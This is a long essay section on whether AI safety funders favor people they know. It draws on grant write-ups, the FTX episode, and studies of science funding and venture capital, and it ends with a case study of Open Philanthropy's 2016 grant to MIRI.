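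Aigner and Cain doubted that models like this explained most discrimination in real labor markets. A large enough gap should encourage someone to develop better tests for the workers employers find hard to judge, and employers who keep misjudging a group should lose out to competitors. AI safety philanthropy has much less of this pressure. A foundation that overlooks good strangers doesn't lose profits to a rival, and a single funder supplies more than half of the money, so noise and bias can both last longer. We can't tell from the model how much of a real funder's gap comes from noise and how much from bias, though studies of science funding and venture capital offer some evidence.

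### Why a hits-based funder should gamble on strangers

Aigner and Cain also considered employers who dislike risk and so pay less to workers whose ability is harder to judge. A hits-based funder should instead favor people who are harder to judge. Suppose an acquaintance and a stranger both have an expected quality of 1, but the funder is fairly sure about the acquaintance. The chance that true quality is above 2 might then be 1.3 percent for the acquaintance and 13 percent for the stranger. If nearly all the value of grants comes from people above 2, the stranger is ten times as good a bet.

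Even a stranger whose proposal looks exactly average is as likely to turn out to be exceptional as an acquaintance who only just reaches the bar. But the stranger is also far more likely to be bad at the job. That matters little if the worst outcome is a wasted grant, but a lot if a careless project could do harm. Karnofsky wanted staff to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best.

In his essay, he defended listening to friends by citing the importance of rare hits. The same reasoning supports taking more chances on people the funder can't yet judge, at least where little is lost if they fail.

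### How trust goes wrong

In the model, funders know how noisy their information is. In practice, they can easily misjudge this with references, because several people may be passing on the same opinion. Suppose three people recommend an applicant, each with a signal of 1.5 and a noise variance of 1. If they formed their views separately, averaging them cuts the noise variance to a third, and the applicant's expected quality is 1.125, just above the bar. If two of them are repeating what the third told them, the noise variance is still 1 and the expected quality is only 0.75.

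Partial overlap is nearly as harmful as complete overlap. If half of the variance in each referee's error comes from a source they all share, a hundred references are slightly less informative than two independent ones.

The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 write-ups show how this can happen. Habryka recommended $27,000 for a forecasting project without assessing it in detail, because BERI and a program at the Future of Humanity Institute had already looked into it. This was a sensible way to save time, but a later funder who saw three backers might assume that all three had investigated the project. In support of a grant to MIRI, Habryka listed both BERI and Jaan Tallinn among the funders he trusted, although Tallinn had funded BERI.

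A grantmaker can also mistake agreement for ability, because people who share the grantmaker's assumptions are easier to follow and their answers already sound plausible. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that he spent a lot of time with the people who most shared his values and way of reasoning, and whom he found most valuable as intellectual peers. He may have been right about them, but someone who chooses advisers this way can't easily tell how much of their advice seems good because it is familiar.

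Zhu justified three $30,000 grants with the same personal reason, that every conversation with the grantee taught Zhu a lot about AI safety. That could be a sign of talent or of a shared outlook. Habryka's support for Turner is more convincing because he admired how Turner worked but doubted the direction of the research.

Friendship may also distort judgment by leading evaluators to withhold criticism. Habryka recommended $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which technically employed him because of how it supported LessWrong's operations. He listed serious doubts about the center and felt no pressure to hold back about it as an organization, but he admitted being slightly more reluctant to speak harshly of individuals because he worked one floor away from them. Leaving out a criticism makes an applicant look better, just as adding praise does, but readers of the write-up can't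 notice the omission.

Funders also help decide who becomes an acquaintance. The center's $150,000 grant was the largest of the round, and Habryka thought its workshops were useful partly because they gave people strong social ties to others working on existential risk. The same round supported a workshop to connect Europeans interested in AI governance and a residential research camp. People who attend such events become easier to judge and therefore easier to fund. Those who don't get a place, or can't take a week off work, remain strangers however good they are. Habryka saw part of the problem, since he wanted people who didn't get along with others at the camp to have another way to meet alignment researchers.

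Strangers can even become less skilled because funders find them hard to judge. Fang and Moro describe a model by the economists Lundberg and Startz in which people decide how much to invest in their skills before employers evaluate them. In the grant example, a stranger who improves by 1 raises the funder's estimate by 0.2, compared with 0.8 for an acquaintance, so the stranger has a quarter of the incentive to improve. A stranger might gain more from a year of meeting grantmakers in Berkeley than from a year of learning mathematics. If enough strangers give up on improving, acquaintances will be better on average, and the funder's preference for them will appear to have been justified from the start.

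### FTX as a test of trust

Before FTX collapsed, the leaders of effective altruism also relied on personal trust, though they were judging a donor rather than an applicant. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, had been an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund. In *A personal statement on FTX*, he wrote, "I had put my trust in Sam".

Some people who had worked closely with Sam Bankman-Fried trusted him much less. Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, helped found his trading firm, Alameda Research. She and other colleagues left in April 2018, partly over risk management and business ethics, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. Bankman-Fried stayed on the board of the Centre's American subsidiary until 2019.

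TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that the movement's leaders had heard from 2018 onward that Bankman-Fried was unethical and duplicitous, and had apparently dismissed the warnings. The leaders said he had deceived them. A commenter on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* quoted from a document that TIME had described, in which former colleagues of Bankman-Fried wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain".

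Defenders reply that Bankman-Fried fooled nearly everyone. Another commenter in that discussion called the movement a victim of his crimes "just like the millions of investors". The warnings also had limits. *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, written by someone who worked at Alameda for about three months in early 2018, notes that staff who left before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper relationship with Alameda. At most, they knew things about Bankman-Fried's character that might have let them predict trouble.

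The reply reasonably defends the leaders as people, but it is a weak argument for relying on personal trust. The argument for relying on acquaintance is that it reveals honesty better than paperwork can. If people who had known Bankman-Fried for years judged him no more accurately than strangers did, they had learned little about his honesty, the quality that acquaintance should reveal best.

The people who left in 2018 had learned something important about Bankman-Fried by working with him every day, but they weren't the ones who decided whether to rely on him. Those who decided had reason to hope the warnings were wrong, because he was promising their movement a fortune. A grantmaker who hears a complaint about a friend also has reason to hope it's wrong, though less money is at stake. We can't judge from FTX how often trust fails, because people remember one spectacular fraud far better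 than the many donors and grantees who deserved the trust they received.

### Checks a grantmaker can apply

Written forecasts let a grantmaker find out whether their trust is justified. Before approving a grant, they write down what success would look like in two years and how likely it is, and note whether they know the applicant. Suppose a grantmaker gives 20 acquaintances a 70 percent chance of success each and 20 strangers a 40 percent chance. If 10 acquaintances and 8 strangers succeed, the forecasts for strangers matched the results and those for acquaintances were 20 points too high. If the forecasts for acquaintances had been accurate, a result that poor would happen by luck only about one time in 20. The grantmaker can then be more skeptical about the next acquaintance. Colleagues who are told about a tie know that bias is possible, but they need a record like this to estimate its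 size.

The Long-Term Future Fund was unusually open about its reasoning, but that reasoning is hard to score without forecasts. Habryka saw "some significant probability" that the $20,000 grant would help his housemate become an excellent researcher. That phrase is too vague to check against what happened later. When Sempere rated the fund's grants against expectations, he had to infer those expectations from write-ups whose reasoning he sometimes found opaque.

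A funder can also test hits-based giving as a whole by counting the hits. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed such a study and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. The count would be more useful for judging trust if it recorded which hits came from people the funder already knew.

A funder can't learn from forecasts about the people it funded which of the strangers it turned down were good. To find out, it has to take chances on some strangers, and small trial grants are a cheap way to do so. The fund did something similar with Metaculus, a forecasting website. Habryka didn't know its founder well, and the fund recommended $70,000 of the $150,000 requested. He could imagine supporting the full amount if the project found a full-time leader. A funder might learn more by paying an unknown researcher $5,000 for a month's work than by rereading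 the proposal, but the fund's minimum grant at the time was $10,000, which ruled out trials that small.

An outside referee helps most when their information doesn't come from people who already support the applicant. Zhu arranged for MIRI researchers to assess the work of all three $30,000 grantees. That was a check on Zhu's own judgment, but a MIRI researcher had already recommended one of the three, and MIRI belonged to the same community. A university specialist who has never met the applicant would be more independent, but might not see why the problem matters. The funder can therefore ask the specialist a narrow question, such as whether a proof is correct or an experiment could work, and decide for itself how important the problem is.

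Grantmakers can also ask each referee how they know what they are reporting, which reveals when several people are repeating an opinion from one source. They can also find out who has stopped working with the applicant and call those people. Applicants seldom list former colleagues like these as references, but in Bankman-Fried's case they were the ones worth hearing from.

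## What science funding and venture capital show about backing people one knows

A funder's friends may do well because the funder knows more about them or because it favors them. The signal model shows how either could happen, but only data can show how much each matters, and AI safety funders haven't published any on applicants' ties. Researchers who studied medical research funding, academic promotion and venture capital, where records are better, found favoritism in most of these settings and useful knowledge in several. Which matters more depends a good deal on how close the tie is.

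### Medical fellowships in Sweden

In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council offered 20 fellowships to researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. Its reviewers gave each of the 114 applicants up to 4 points for scientific competence. Wennerås and Wold had to go to court to see the scores, which they analyzed in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997). They measured publication records in impact points, which count papers in widely cited journals more heavily. They then estimated how much a tie to someone on the committee added to an applicant's score, compared with applicants of the same sex with the same record.

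A tie added 0.22 points to an applicant's competence score. An applicant without one needed 67 more impact points to get the same score, and the average applicant had only 40 in total. Applicants with ties had also published more than the rest, but the 0.22 points were in addition to what they got for their publications.

The council didn't let reviewers score applicants they were affiliated with, so the extra points came from the other committee members. Wennerås and Wold concluded that these members had raised their scores for a colleague's associate. But the members may also have known the applicant's laboratory, or heard good things about the applicant that a publication list doesn't show. The study can't rule this out because it didn't track how the applicants' research turned out. It also included few applicants with ties, roughly 14 or about one in eight, and the bonus could plausibly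 have been worth anything from 29 to 105 impact points.

The same study found that men scored 0.21 points higher than equally productive women. When other researchers repeated the analysis with newer applications to the council, women leading projects scored about 10 percent higher than men. *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position* (Holst and Hägg, 2017) then reported an advantage for European men at the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm. The gender results have therefore been inconsistent, but both studies of the council found an advantage for applicants with a tie. In the newer study, that advantage was about 15 percent for both men and women.

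Ties also seem to affect judgments of finished work. The journal PLOS ONE asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper is scientifically valid. Across 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts, reviewers' ratings were about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer the reviewer and author were in the network of co-authors. Because the work was already done, this pattern can't be fully explained by the benefit that defenders of personal trust cite, which is that it helps funders predict what an applicant will do.

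### A lottery for Spanish professorships

From 2002 to 2006, Spanish academics who wanted to become associate or full professors had to pass a national exam before a committee of seven. Officials chose the members by lottery from all eligible professors in the discipline. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used this lottery as a natural experiment. Suppose two candidates each have one former co-author among the eligible professors, and only one of those co-authors is drawn. The average difference in outcomes across many such pairs is the effect of having a co-author on the committee.

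The study covered 967 exams and 31,750 applications, of which about 11 percent succeeded. It also followed the successful candidates' research for five years.

| Tie to a committee member | Increase in chance of promotion | Later research, compared with other promoted candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 9 points (78%) | Worse |
| Colleague from the same university | 4 points (35%) | Worse |
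| Contact through a doctoral thesis committee | 2 points (19%) | Better, mainly in junior posts |
| Indirect, such as a shared co-author | None detected | No clear difference |

The former students whom advisers helped to promote had weaker research records than other successful candidates, both before and after the exam. This suggests that advisers did not use their years of private knowledge about these students to pick out the best researchers. The professors who seem to have used their knowledge well had only met the candidate around a thesis defense. Among new associate professors, each such contact went with later research that was 0.25 standard deviations better, a modest but clear difference.

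Zinovyeva and Bagues concluded that there may be an optimal distance between evaluator and candidate. Someone at that distance knows more about the candidate than a stranger does and has less reason than a close associate to do the candidate a favor. Advisers may also have valued qualities that publications don't capture, such as a willingness to help colleagues. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubted that this could explain such a large advantage, because eligible evaluators had named publications as the most important factor in promotion. Their conclusion about advisers, colleagues and co-authors also appears in the journal article, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015).

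The lottery also shows that a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of connections. In exams for full professor, candidates who faced their own adviser or a co-author were three times as likely to succeed as candidates with no connection on the committee, partly because well-connected candidates tended to be better researchers. Comparing the acceptance rates of AI safety insiders and outsiders would reveal only the simple gap, because applicants' connections to funders aren't assigned at random.

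Two other results raise concerns about a small field with highly regarded grantmakers. Evaluators with strong research records favored their connections about as much as evaluators with weaker records did. In smaller disciplines, candidates had more ties to the committee, and close ties helped them more.

Spain had a rule against professors judging people very close to them, but professors mostly ignored it. Of 832 who were drawn for a committee that would examine their own doctoral students, only 22 stepped down, about the same proportion as among evaluators in general. The Spanish figures therefore show the effect of close ties without effective restraints.

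### How to tell knowledge from favoritism

We can't tell whether funders are using what they know about applicants or just favoring them unless we know how good the proposals really were, including the rejected ones. The table gives hypothetical chances of funding for weak and strong proposals.

| Reviewer's relation to the applicant | Weak proposal | Strong proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No tie | 10% | 30% |
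| Tie, and the reviewer only favors the applicant | 20% | 40% |
| Tie, and the reviewer only knows more | 5% | 35% |
| Tie, and the reviewer does both | 15% | 45% |

Favoritism raises the chances of both weak and strong proposals, while a reviewer's knowledge helps strong proposals and hurts weak ones because the reviewer can tell them apart. In the last row, applicants with ties do better on average, and reviewers also distinguish more sharply between good and bad proposals.

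Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, applied this idea to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In simplified form, the economist Danielle Li estimated:

chance of funding = a + b × tie + c × quality + d × (tie × quality)

The number b measures favoritism, since it is what a tie adds regardless of quality. The number d measures knowledge, since it is how much more quality affects the decision when there is a tie. If we score a weak proposal as −1 and a strong one as +1, the last row of the table has b = 10 and d = 5 percentage points. When a funder accepts only a few proposals, knowledge can also raise the average chance of people with ties, as we saw in the signal model, so Li adjusted for how selective each committee was.

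The hardest part was measuring the quality of rejected proposals. Li studied R01 grants, which average $1.7 million and for which NIH expects substantial early results. Applicants have often nearly finished some publishable work before they apply, and many publish it even if NIH turns them down. Li matched the words in each proposal's title with papers the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Li then measured quality by how often other scientists later cited these papers. To check this measure, Li compared funded and unfunded proposals with the same score and found that the funded ones didn't have systematically more citations.

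Li counted a reviewer as tied to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so simply comparing applicants with and without ties could not have separated the effect of ties from that of merit. Li therefore used a difference between the committees' permanent and temporary members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and usually give first opinions on eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members handle one or two. The two groups have similar research records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants should be about equally good, but those cited by more permanent members have ties to more influential reviewers.

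The study covered 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, about a quarter of which won funding. Before any adjustment, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant was associated with a 3.3-percentage-point higher chance of a grant. The difference fell to 0.7 points once Li accounted for the applicant's record and the total number of reviewers who had cited them, so most of the apparent advantage of a tie came from differences between the applicants.

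Li attributed about 0.5 points to favoritism, as much as an applicant would gain by improving the proposal by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the reviewers also knew more about the applicants they had ties to. An extra 100 citations raised an applicant's chance by 1.09 points with a tie to a permanent member, compared with 0.67 points without one.

Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated applicants with these ties like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 percent fewer citations and publications. The loss would have been similar for the most highly cited papers, which matters to funders seeking a few big hits. So the benefit of the reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their favoritism, though Li writes in the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*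 (2017), that it did so only "weakly".

The differences between committees were far larger. At the median committee, a proposal one standard deviation better had a 6.3 percent higher chance of funding. At a committee three-quarters of the way up the ranking, the chance was 13.3 percent higher, and at the bottom quarter to third of committees, better proposals were less likely to be funded. Ignoring ties would have lowered the median only to 4.7 percent. A funder that wants to choose better might gain more from finding out which evaluators choose well than from using or banning ties.

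This study is good evidence for using reviewers who know an applicant's work, but it provides little evidence about reviewers who know the applicant socially. The ties Li studied were between people who worked on related problems, and some may never have met. NIH bars reviewers from deliberating or voting on applications from their co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues. The study therefore doesn't prove that acquaintance improves decisions, though defenders of AI safety funders could cite it that way.

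Citations are also an imperfect measure of merit. If scientists cite famous colleagues because they are famous, reviewers who favor famous applicants will seem to have chosen well. Li's comparison reduces this problem, because applicants cited by the same number of reviewers should be similarly well known. But if nearly everyone in a field overrates the same approach, both citations and grants will favor it, and the comparison can't remove that bias.

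The calculation also can't include people who never entered the field. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) quotes Li's worry that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might look at a "very clubby" field and go elsewhere. Li told Jessica Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect bias may also put less effort into their research and applications. A review system could therefore choose well among its applicants and still do badly over time because good people stop applying.

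### Testing for favors without a measure of quality

Citations are plentiful in biomedicine, but much AI safety work produces few of them, and think tanks and training programs produce almost none. A newer method doesn't require measuring how good people turned out to be. *Promotion through Connections* (Bramoullé and Huremović, 2017, revised June 2026) uses only what candidates' records showed when they applied and whose applications succeeded.

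The method separates favors from information by comparing how ties affect candidates who look weak on paper and candidates who look strong. Without ties to the committee, a candidate with a thin record might have a 12 percent chance of promotion, and one with an excellent record an 88 percent chance. If ties convey only information, the committee will discover hidden strengths in some people with thin records and hidden faults in some with excellent ones, so the chances might become 21 and 79 percent. If ties bring only favors, both candidates gain, and the chances might become 21 and 94 percent. The weaker candidate's chances rise equally in both cases, so only the stronger candidate's chances can be used to distinguish favors from information.

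In terms of the model, where Λ is an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability:

chance of promotion = Λ((record + B) / σ)

B is the size of the favor, which is zero for people without ties. The number σ is 1 for people without ties and larger when the committee has extra information about a candidate. A larger σ makes decisions look more random to an outsider, who can't see the information behind them. In the example, the records score −2 and 2, σ is 1.5 when ties bring only information, and B is 0.7 when they bring only a favor.

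Bramoullé and Huremović applied the method to the Spanish exams, to 69,020 applications for a similar Italian qualification, and to the promotion of provincial leaders in China. They found favors in all three countries and at every level, but they found useful information only among candidates for associate professor, in both Spain and Italy. That makes sense, because committees have less to go on when a candidate is young. By the time someone applies to be a full professor, the public record shows most of what a friend could tell the committee.

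This result complicates the test that compares how often a funder accepts acquaintances and strangers whose proposals blind reviewers rate as mediocre. If a proposal shows little of what the applicant can do, even a well-informed and unbiased funder would accept more of the acquaintances, so the test works only if the reviewers' ratings closely match real quality. Better evidence would be how often a funder rejects acquaintances whose proposals look excellent. A funder that uses what it knows honestly should do this fairly often, since what it knows about an acquaintance will sometimes be unfavorable. The Coefficient grantmaker who had specific information against organizations that another funder had backed was using personal knowledge in this way.

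The method works only if chance largely decides who has a friend on the committee, as the lotteries did in Spain and Italy. It also requires a lot of data and has to assume a particular statistical form for the information that committees have and outsiders don't. Even the Spanish exams had too few candidates with a roughly even chance of promotion to support the most flexible version of the method. An AI safety fund could assign applications to its grantmakers at random, but with about 800 applications a year, it would need many years to detect anything except a very large effect.

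Evidence from publishing shows that favoritism doesn't always outweigh the information that connections provide. Bramoullé and Huremović point to earlier research on leading economics and finance journals, where articles by authors connected to the editors tended to receive more citations than others. Editors seem to have used their contacts to find better papers. An editor's reputation depends on what the journal publishes, whereas members of a Spanish committee never had to work with the person they had promoted, unless it was a colleague. A grantmaker who expects to be judged on results may behave more like the editor, provided that somebody eventually checks the results.

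### Reviewers who are hard on their own subject

A reviewer's closeness to a subject can also work against an applicant. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports that, in an experiment with blinded review, reviewers judged proposals more harshly when they were closer to their own expertise. Li found the opposite at NIH, where reviewers saw applicants' names and favored those whose work they had cited.

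Both results can be right. A specialist notices weaknesses in a proposal that a reviewer from another field would miss, and blinding leaves the specialist little but the proposal to judge. When reviewers see a name, respect for the person's earlier work or hope of more money for their own specialty may outweigh those weaknesses. This is only one possible explanation, since the two settings also differed in other ways. But if it is correct, removing names from AI safety applications might put some insiders at a disadvantage. Those who work on the same topics as the reviewers could score lower than outsiders whose topics the reviewers understand less well.

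Reviewers also influence one another. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects competing for more than $300,000. The experimenters showed evaluators scores, supposedly from other reviewers, that were either better or worse than their own. Evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing worse ones than to raise them after seeing better ones. Whether the other reviewers came from a similar field made no measurable difference.

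A group that discusses scores will therefore tend to talk itself out of unusual projects. The Long-Term Future Fund guards against this by preferring projects that one manager loved to those that everyone mildly liked. But this helps only applicants who have a champion, and those who already know a manager are more likely to have one. The preference may help the fund find hits while widening the gap between acquaintances and strangers. The fund could keep most of the benefit and narrow the gap by having managers score proposals separately before they talk, and by asking someone to argue for promising applicants whom nobody knows.

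### Venture investors who resemble each other

Venture capital is the closest commercial parallel to hits-based giving. Investors buy stakes in young companies, most of which will disappoint, and hope that a few do extremely well. They often invest together, so researchers can study homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, by looking at which partners investors choose.

Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016), in *The cost of friendship*, found that venture capitalists were more likely to invest together if they shared an ethnic, educational or career background. These joint investments were less likely to succeed, and the harm was greatest in early-stage companies. The tests suggested that this was mostly because the partners made poor decisions after investing, rather than because they chose worse companies. If that is right, checking how an investor chose a company would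 miss most of the problem.

After the first grant, grantmakers also advise the grantee, respond when a project is in trouble, and decide whether to renew. Coefficient lets some renewals skip an early round of internal review, which saves time but removes a chance for someone less close to the project to ask whether it is working. People with similar backgrounds may find it harder to tell each other that a project they both liked should end.

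Long relationships seem to have drawbacks as well. Du and Hellmann, in *Getting Tired of Your Friends*, studied the 50 leading American venture capital firms. Firms with a deeper history of investing together had less success in selling the companies they backed or taking them public, even after Du and Hellmann allowed for the possibility that success and closeness affect each other. An old partner is easy to work with, but a firm that keeps returning to one may miss better partners elsewhere. The firms later invested together less often, apparently in response to disappointing results.

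Both studies concern ties between investors. They don't test whether investors choose better when they know the founder, so they don't show whether a grantmaker should fund a former colleague. In AI safety, the closest parallel is several funders with the same background supporting the same organization. An applicant with five backers who all came out of effective altruism may have fewer people willing to challenge it than one with two backers who think differently from each other.

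### What carries over to AI safety

The evidence supports knowing an applicant's work, as Li's reviewers did, and knowing a young applicant slightly, as the Spanish examiners did when they had met someone at a thesis defense. It gives much less support to judging one's own student, co-author or colleague. By this standard, the Long-Term Future Fund was better justified in supporting Alex Turner after reading his posts than when its managers recommended a housemate and a former business partner. Those two grants may have been good, but in Spain the examiners with the closest ties to candidates had the most private information and appear to have used it worst.

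Personal knowledge is also more useful for small grants to beginners than for large grants to established organizations. When an organization has existed for five years and asks for $70 million, a grantmaker should be able to judge it by its work. Being friends with its director adds less information but leaves just as much room for favors. This extrapolates a long way from results about junior and senior professors to organizations. But if it holds, funders need the most protection from personal ties on their largest grants.

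AI safety has far fewer funders than the settings in these studies, which mostly makes bias more harmful. A founder whom one venture firm overlooks can try dozens of others, but an AI safety researcher whom the main funder misjudges may have to leave the field. Talented people who expect this may never enter, which was Li's worry about clubby fields. Having few funders could help in one respect, because a funder that sees most of a field can compare more people and learn more about them. This helps strangers only if the funder makes use of that position to get to know them.

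Results in AI safety also come more slowly than in venture capital and are harder to interpret. A venture firm eventually learns whether it sold a company at a profit, and the firms that Du and Hellmann studied seem to have adjusted their relationships when results were poor. An alignment grant may never produce a result that clear, so funders are slower to notice that they have overrated their friends, who may themselves have a say in what counts as success. Vague results also make an applicant's public record less informative, which gives funders more reason to consult people who know the applicant, but also more reason to check those people's judgment.

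Rules on conflicts of interest are weaker too. NIH excludes an applicant's colleagues and co-authors from the decision, while the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019 published write-ups by managers who disclosed such ties and recommended the grants anyway. The Spanish exams are therefore a better guide than NIH to what close ties might do in AI safety, because the small net benefit Li found came from a system that had already removed the ties most likely to cause trouble. In the Swedish fellowships, applicants kept their advantage even when the person they knew didn't score them, which suggests that excluding conflicted reviewers isn't always enough.

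Finally, each evaluator has more power at Coefficient, where a typical grant needs only an investigator and one approver. NIH committees had about 30 people at each meeting. A Spanish professor had one vote in seven, and still raised a former student's chance of promotion by more than three-quarters. A friend's opinion could count for far more at Coefficient than it did in any of these studies. So could the friend's knowledge, which means this arrangement gains more from good private information, and loses more from bias, than a larger panel would.

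## Judging one grant in full: MIRI in 2016

Open Philanthropy awarded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 in August 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. A critic can describe the grant as money for old acquaintances whose work had done badly in review, and a defender as a careful bet on an unusual group. The funder published enough of its reasoning to test both descriptions.

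Classifying MIRI as an insider requires no coding rule, because Open Philanthropy wrote that it considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community and not part of mainstream academia. Years of informal conversations with MIRI had also helped persuade the funder to take up AI risk.

### What MIRI studied

MIRI wanted to know how to design an AI system that would reliably pursue its objectives, even in situations its designers had never imagined. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued that researchers could start on the foundations of this problem right away. This work was mostly mathematics about what good reasoning is.

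Much of the work was on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that a computer could settle in principle but not in the time available. An example is the claim that some very distant digit of pi is 7. Ordinary probability theory gives this claim a probability of either 0 or 1, because the definition of pi already fixes the answer. But someone who can't compute the digit should give the claim a probability of about 1 in 10, and their probabilities for all ten digits should add up to 1. MIRI was looking for general rules for this kind of reasoning.

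MIRI also studied programs that reason about themselves. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after proving the new version is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a powerful logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't automatically trust every proof its successor would accept. One MIRI paper got around this with a tower of logical systems, each of which can prove the consistency of the one below it.

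MIRI didn't plan to build AI out of these tools. Its executive director, Nate Soares, expected that making smarter-than-human AI safe would be very hard unless somebody understood in principle how it reasoned. Soares wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that the funder's advisors probably disagreed with MIRI about how hard it would be, and about whether basic research could change what kind of advanced AI came first. A reviewer couldn't settle either question by checking a proof.

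### The review

MIRI submitted three finished papers, an unfinished draft and a result it had not yet written up, all from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy gave each of the three papers and the draft to two of its four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, assessed the unwritten result, after MIRI presented it to them.

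Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Nick Beckstead, the main investigator, talked to MIRI about its management and budget. Beckstead, Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and the advisors then met for a full day to discuss what they had learned.

An unknown laboratory asking for $500,000 would have been very unlikely to get this much attention. As in the signal model, being well known helped by bringing a closer look, but in this case the review made the funder less willing to pay.

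The choice of papers limited what anyone could conclude from them. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that leaned toward work by MIRI's newer staff, partly to see whether another researcher would be worth funding. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped to write. The final set left out a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another. Soares had listed that paper among MIRI's top results and expected it to impress reviewers more than any of the four they read.

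### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. The advisors agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, in which systems learn from large amounts of data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. AI companies have since built their most capable systems with deep learning.

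The funder summed up its advisors' view of MIRI's productivity by comparing all the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would get much more done. This was a harsh judgment of an organization then spending about $1.65 million a year, even though the five items reviewed were only part of its output.

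The individual reviews differed more than that summary suggests. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of the paper on self-reasoning programs estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. This review was the notable exception to the reviewers' generally low opinion. One reviewer of a paper on predicting the results of long computations thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two", while another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write up a correct proof.

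Even the funder's advisors disagreed about the paper on self-reasoning programs. One found it about as promising as other AI safety research they had seen proposed, and another found it less promising than usual. The second thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but doubted that future AI systems would reason by proving theorems. Both advisors knew the field, so more expertise wouldn't necessarily have reduced their disagreement.

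Some outside reviewers also judged the work by standards MIRI didn't accept. One objected that an algorithm's running time grew double-exponentially and so was useless in practice. Soares replied that no earlier method of ideal reasoning could run on a computer at all, so even an impractically slow algorithm was progress. Outside specialists were more useful on narrower questions. A reviewer found gaps in the proof of one paper's main result. Soares admitted the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI then published clarifications.

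### MIRI's forecast of bad reviews

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave each of the four papers an 8 to 25 percent chance of a "good" rating from outside reviewers, and thought "meh" was the most likely rating for three of them. The forecast was accurate overall but wrong in some details. Soares gave the paper on self-reasoning programs only a 10 percent chance of a good rating, and would have been quite surprised if anyone had called the result whose proof had gaps incorrect.

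MIRI also warned that unless reviewers had time for much more discussion with its staff, they would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its senior researcher, had argued that the ideas most useful for safe AI would look simple in hindsight, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with the answer.

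If MIRI was right about this, the reviews contained little information. Suppose a funder thinks some research has a 20 percent chance of being valuable, and that reviewers dislike 95 percent of worthless research of this kind.

| How often reviewers dislike valuable research of this kind | Chance that the research is valuable, after bad reviews |
|---|---|
| 95% | 20% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 40% | 10% |

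We can't tell from MIRI's accurate forecast which row applies. A group with valuable but hard-to-explain ideas would predict bad reviews, and so would a group that knew its results were weak. And if only people who have spent years with MIRI can judge its work, a funder has to rely on people who are likely to share MIRI's outlook.

Christiano had been thinking about these topics for longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. But he had also worked with MIRI, and in the Spanish exams, evaluators promoted their own co-authors and former students too readily. His optimism could have come from deeper understanding or from his connection to MIRI.

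### Reasons for paying anyway

Some of the reasons Open Philanthropy gave for the grant would apply to a capable stranger, while others depended on MIRI's history or its place in the community.

| Reason | Could an outsider have benefited? |
|---|---|
| The funder might be wrong about unusual research that few others would support | Yes |
| The grant would add researchers and a different way of thinking to the field | Yes |
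| MIRI had started a second agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning | Yes, with a similarly promising new plan |
| MIRI worked only on AI risk and could use more money right away | Yes, if it already had a suitable organization |
| Senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review | Yes, but only if the funder chose to review it this closely |
| MIRI had drawn attention early to the problem of giving AI the right goals | Only with a long record in the field |
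| MIRI had helped other researchers, effective altruists and two of the funder's grantees | Very unlikely |
| MIRI shared the funder's values, particularly those of effective altruism | Only by sharing the movement's outlook |

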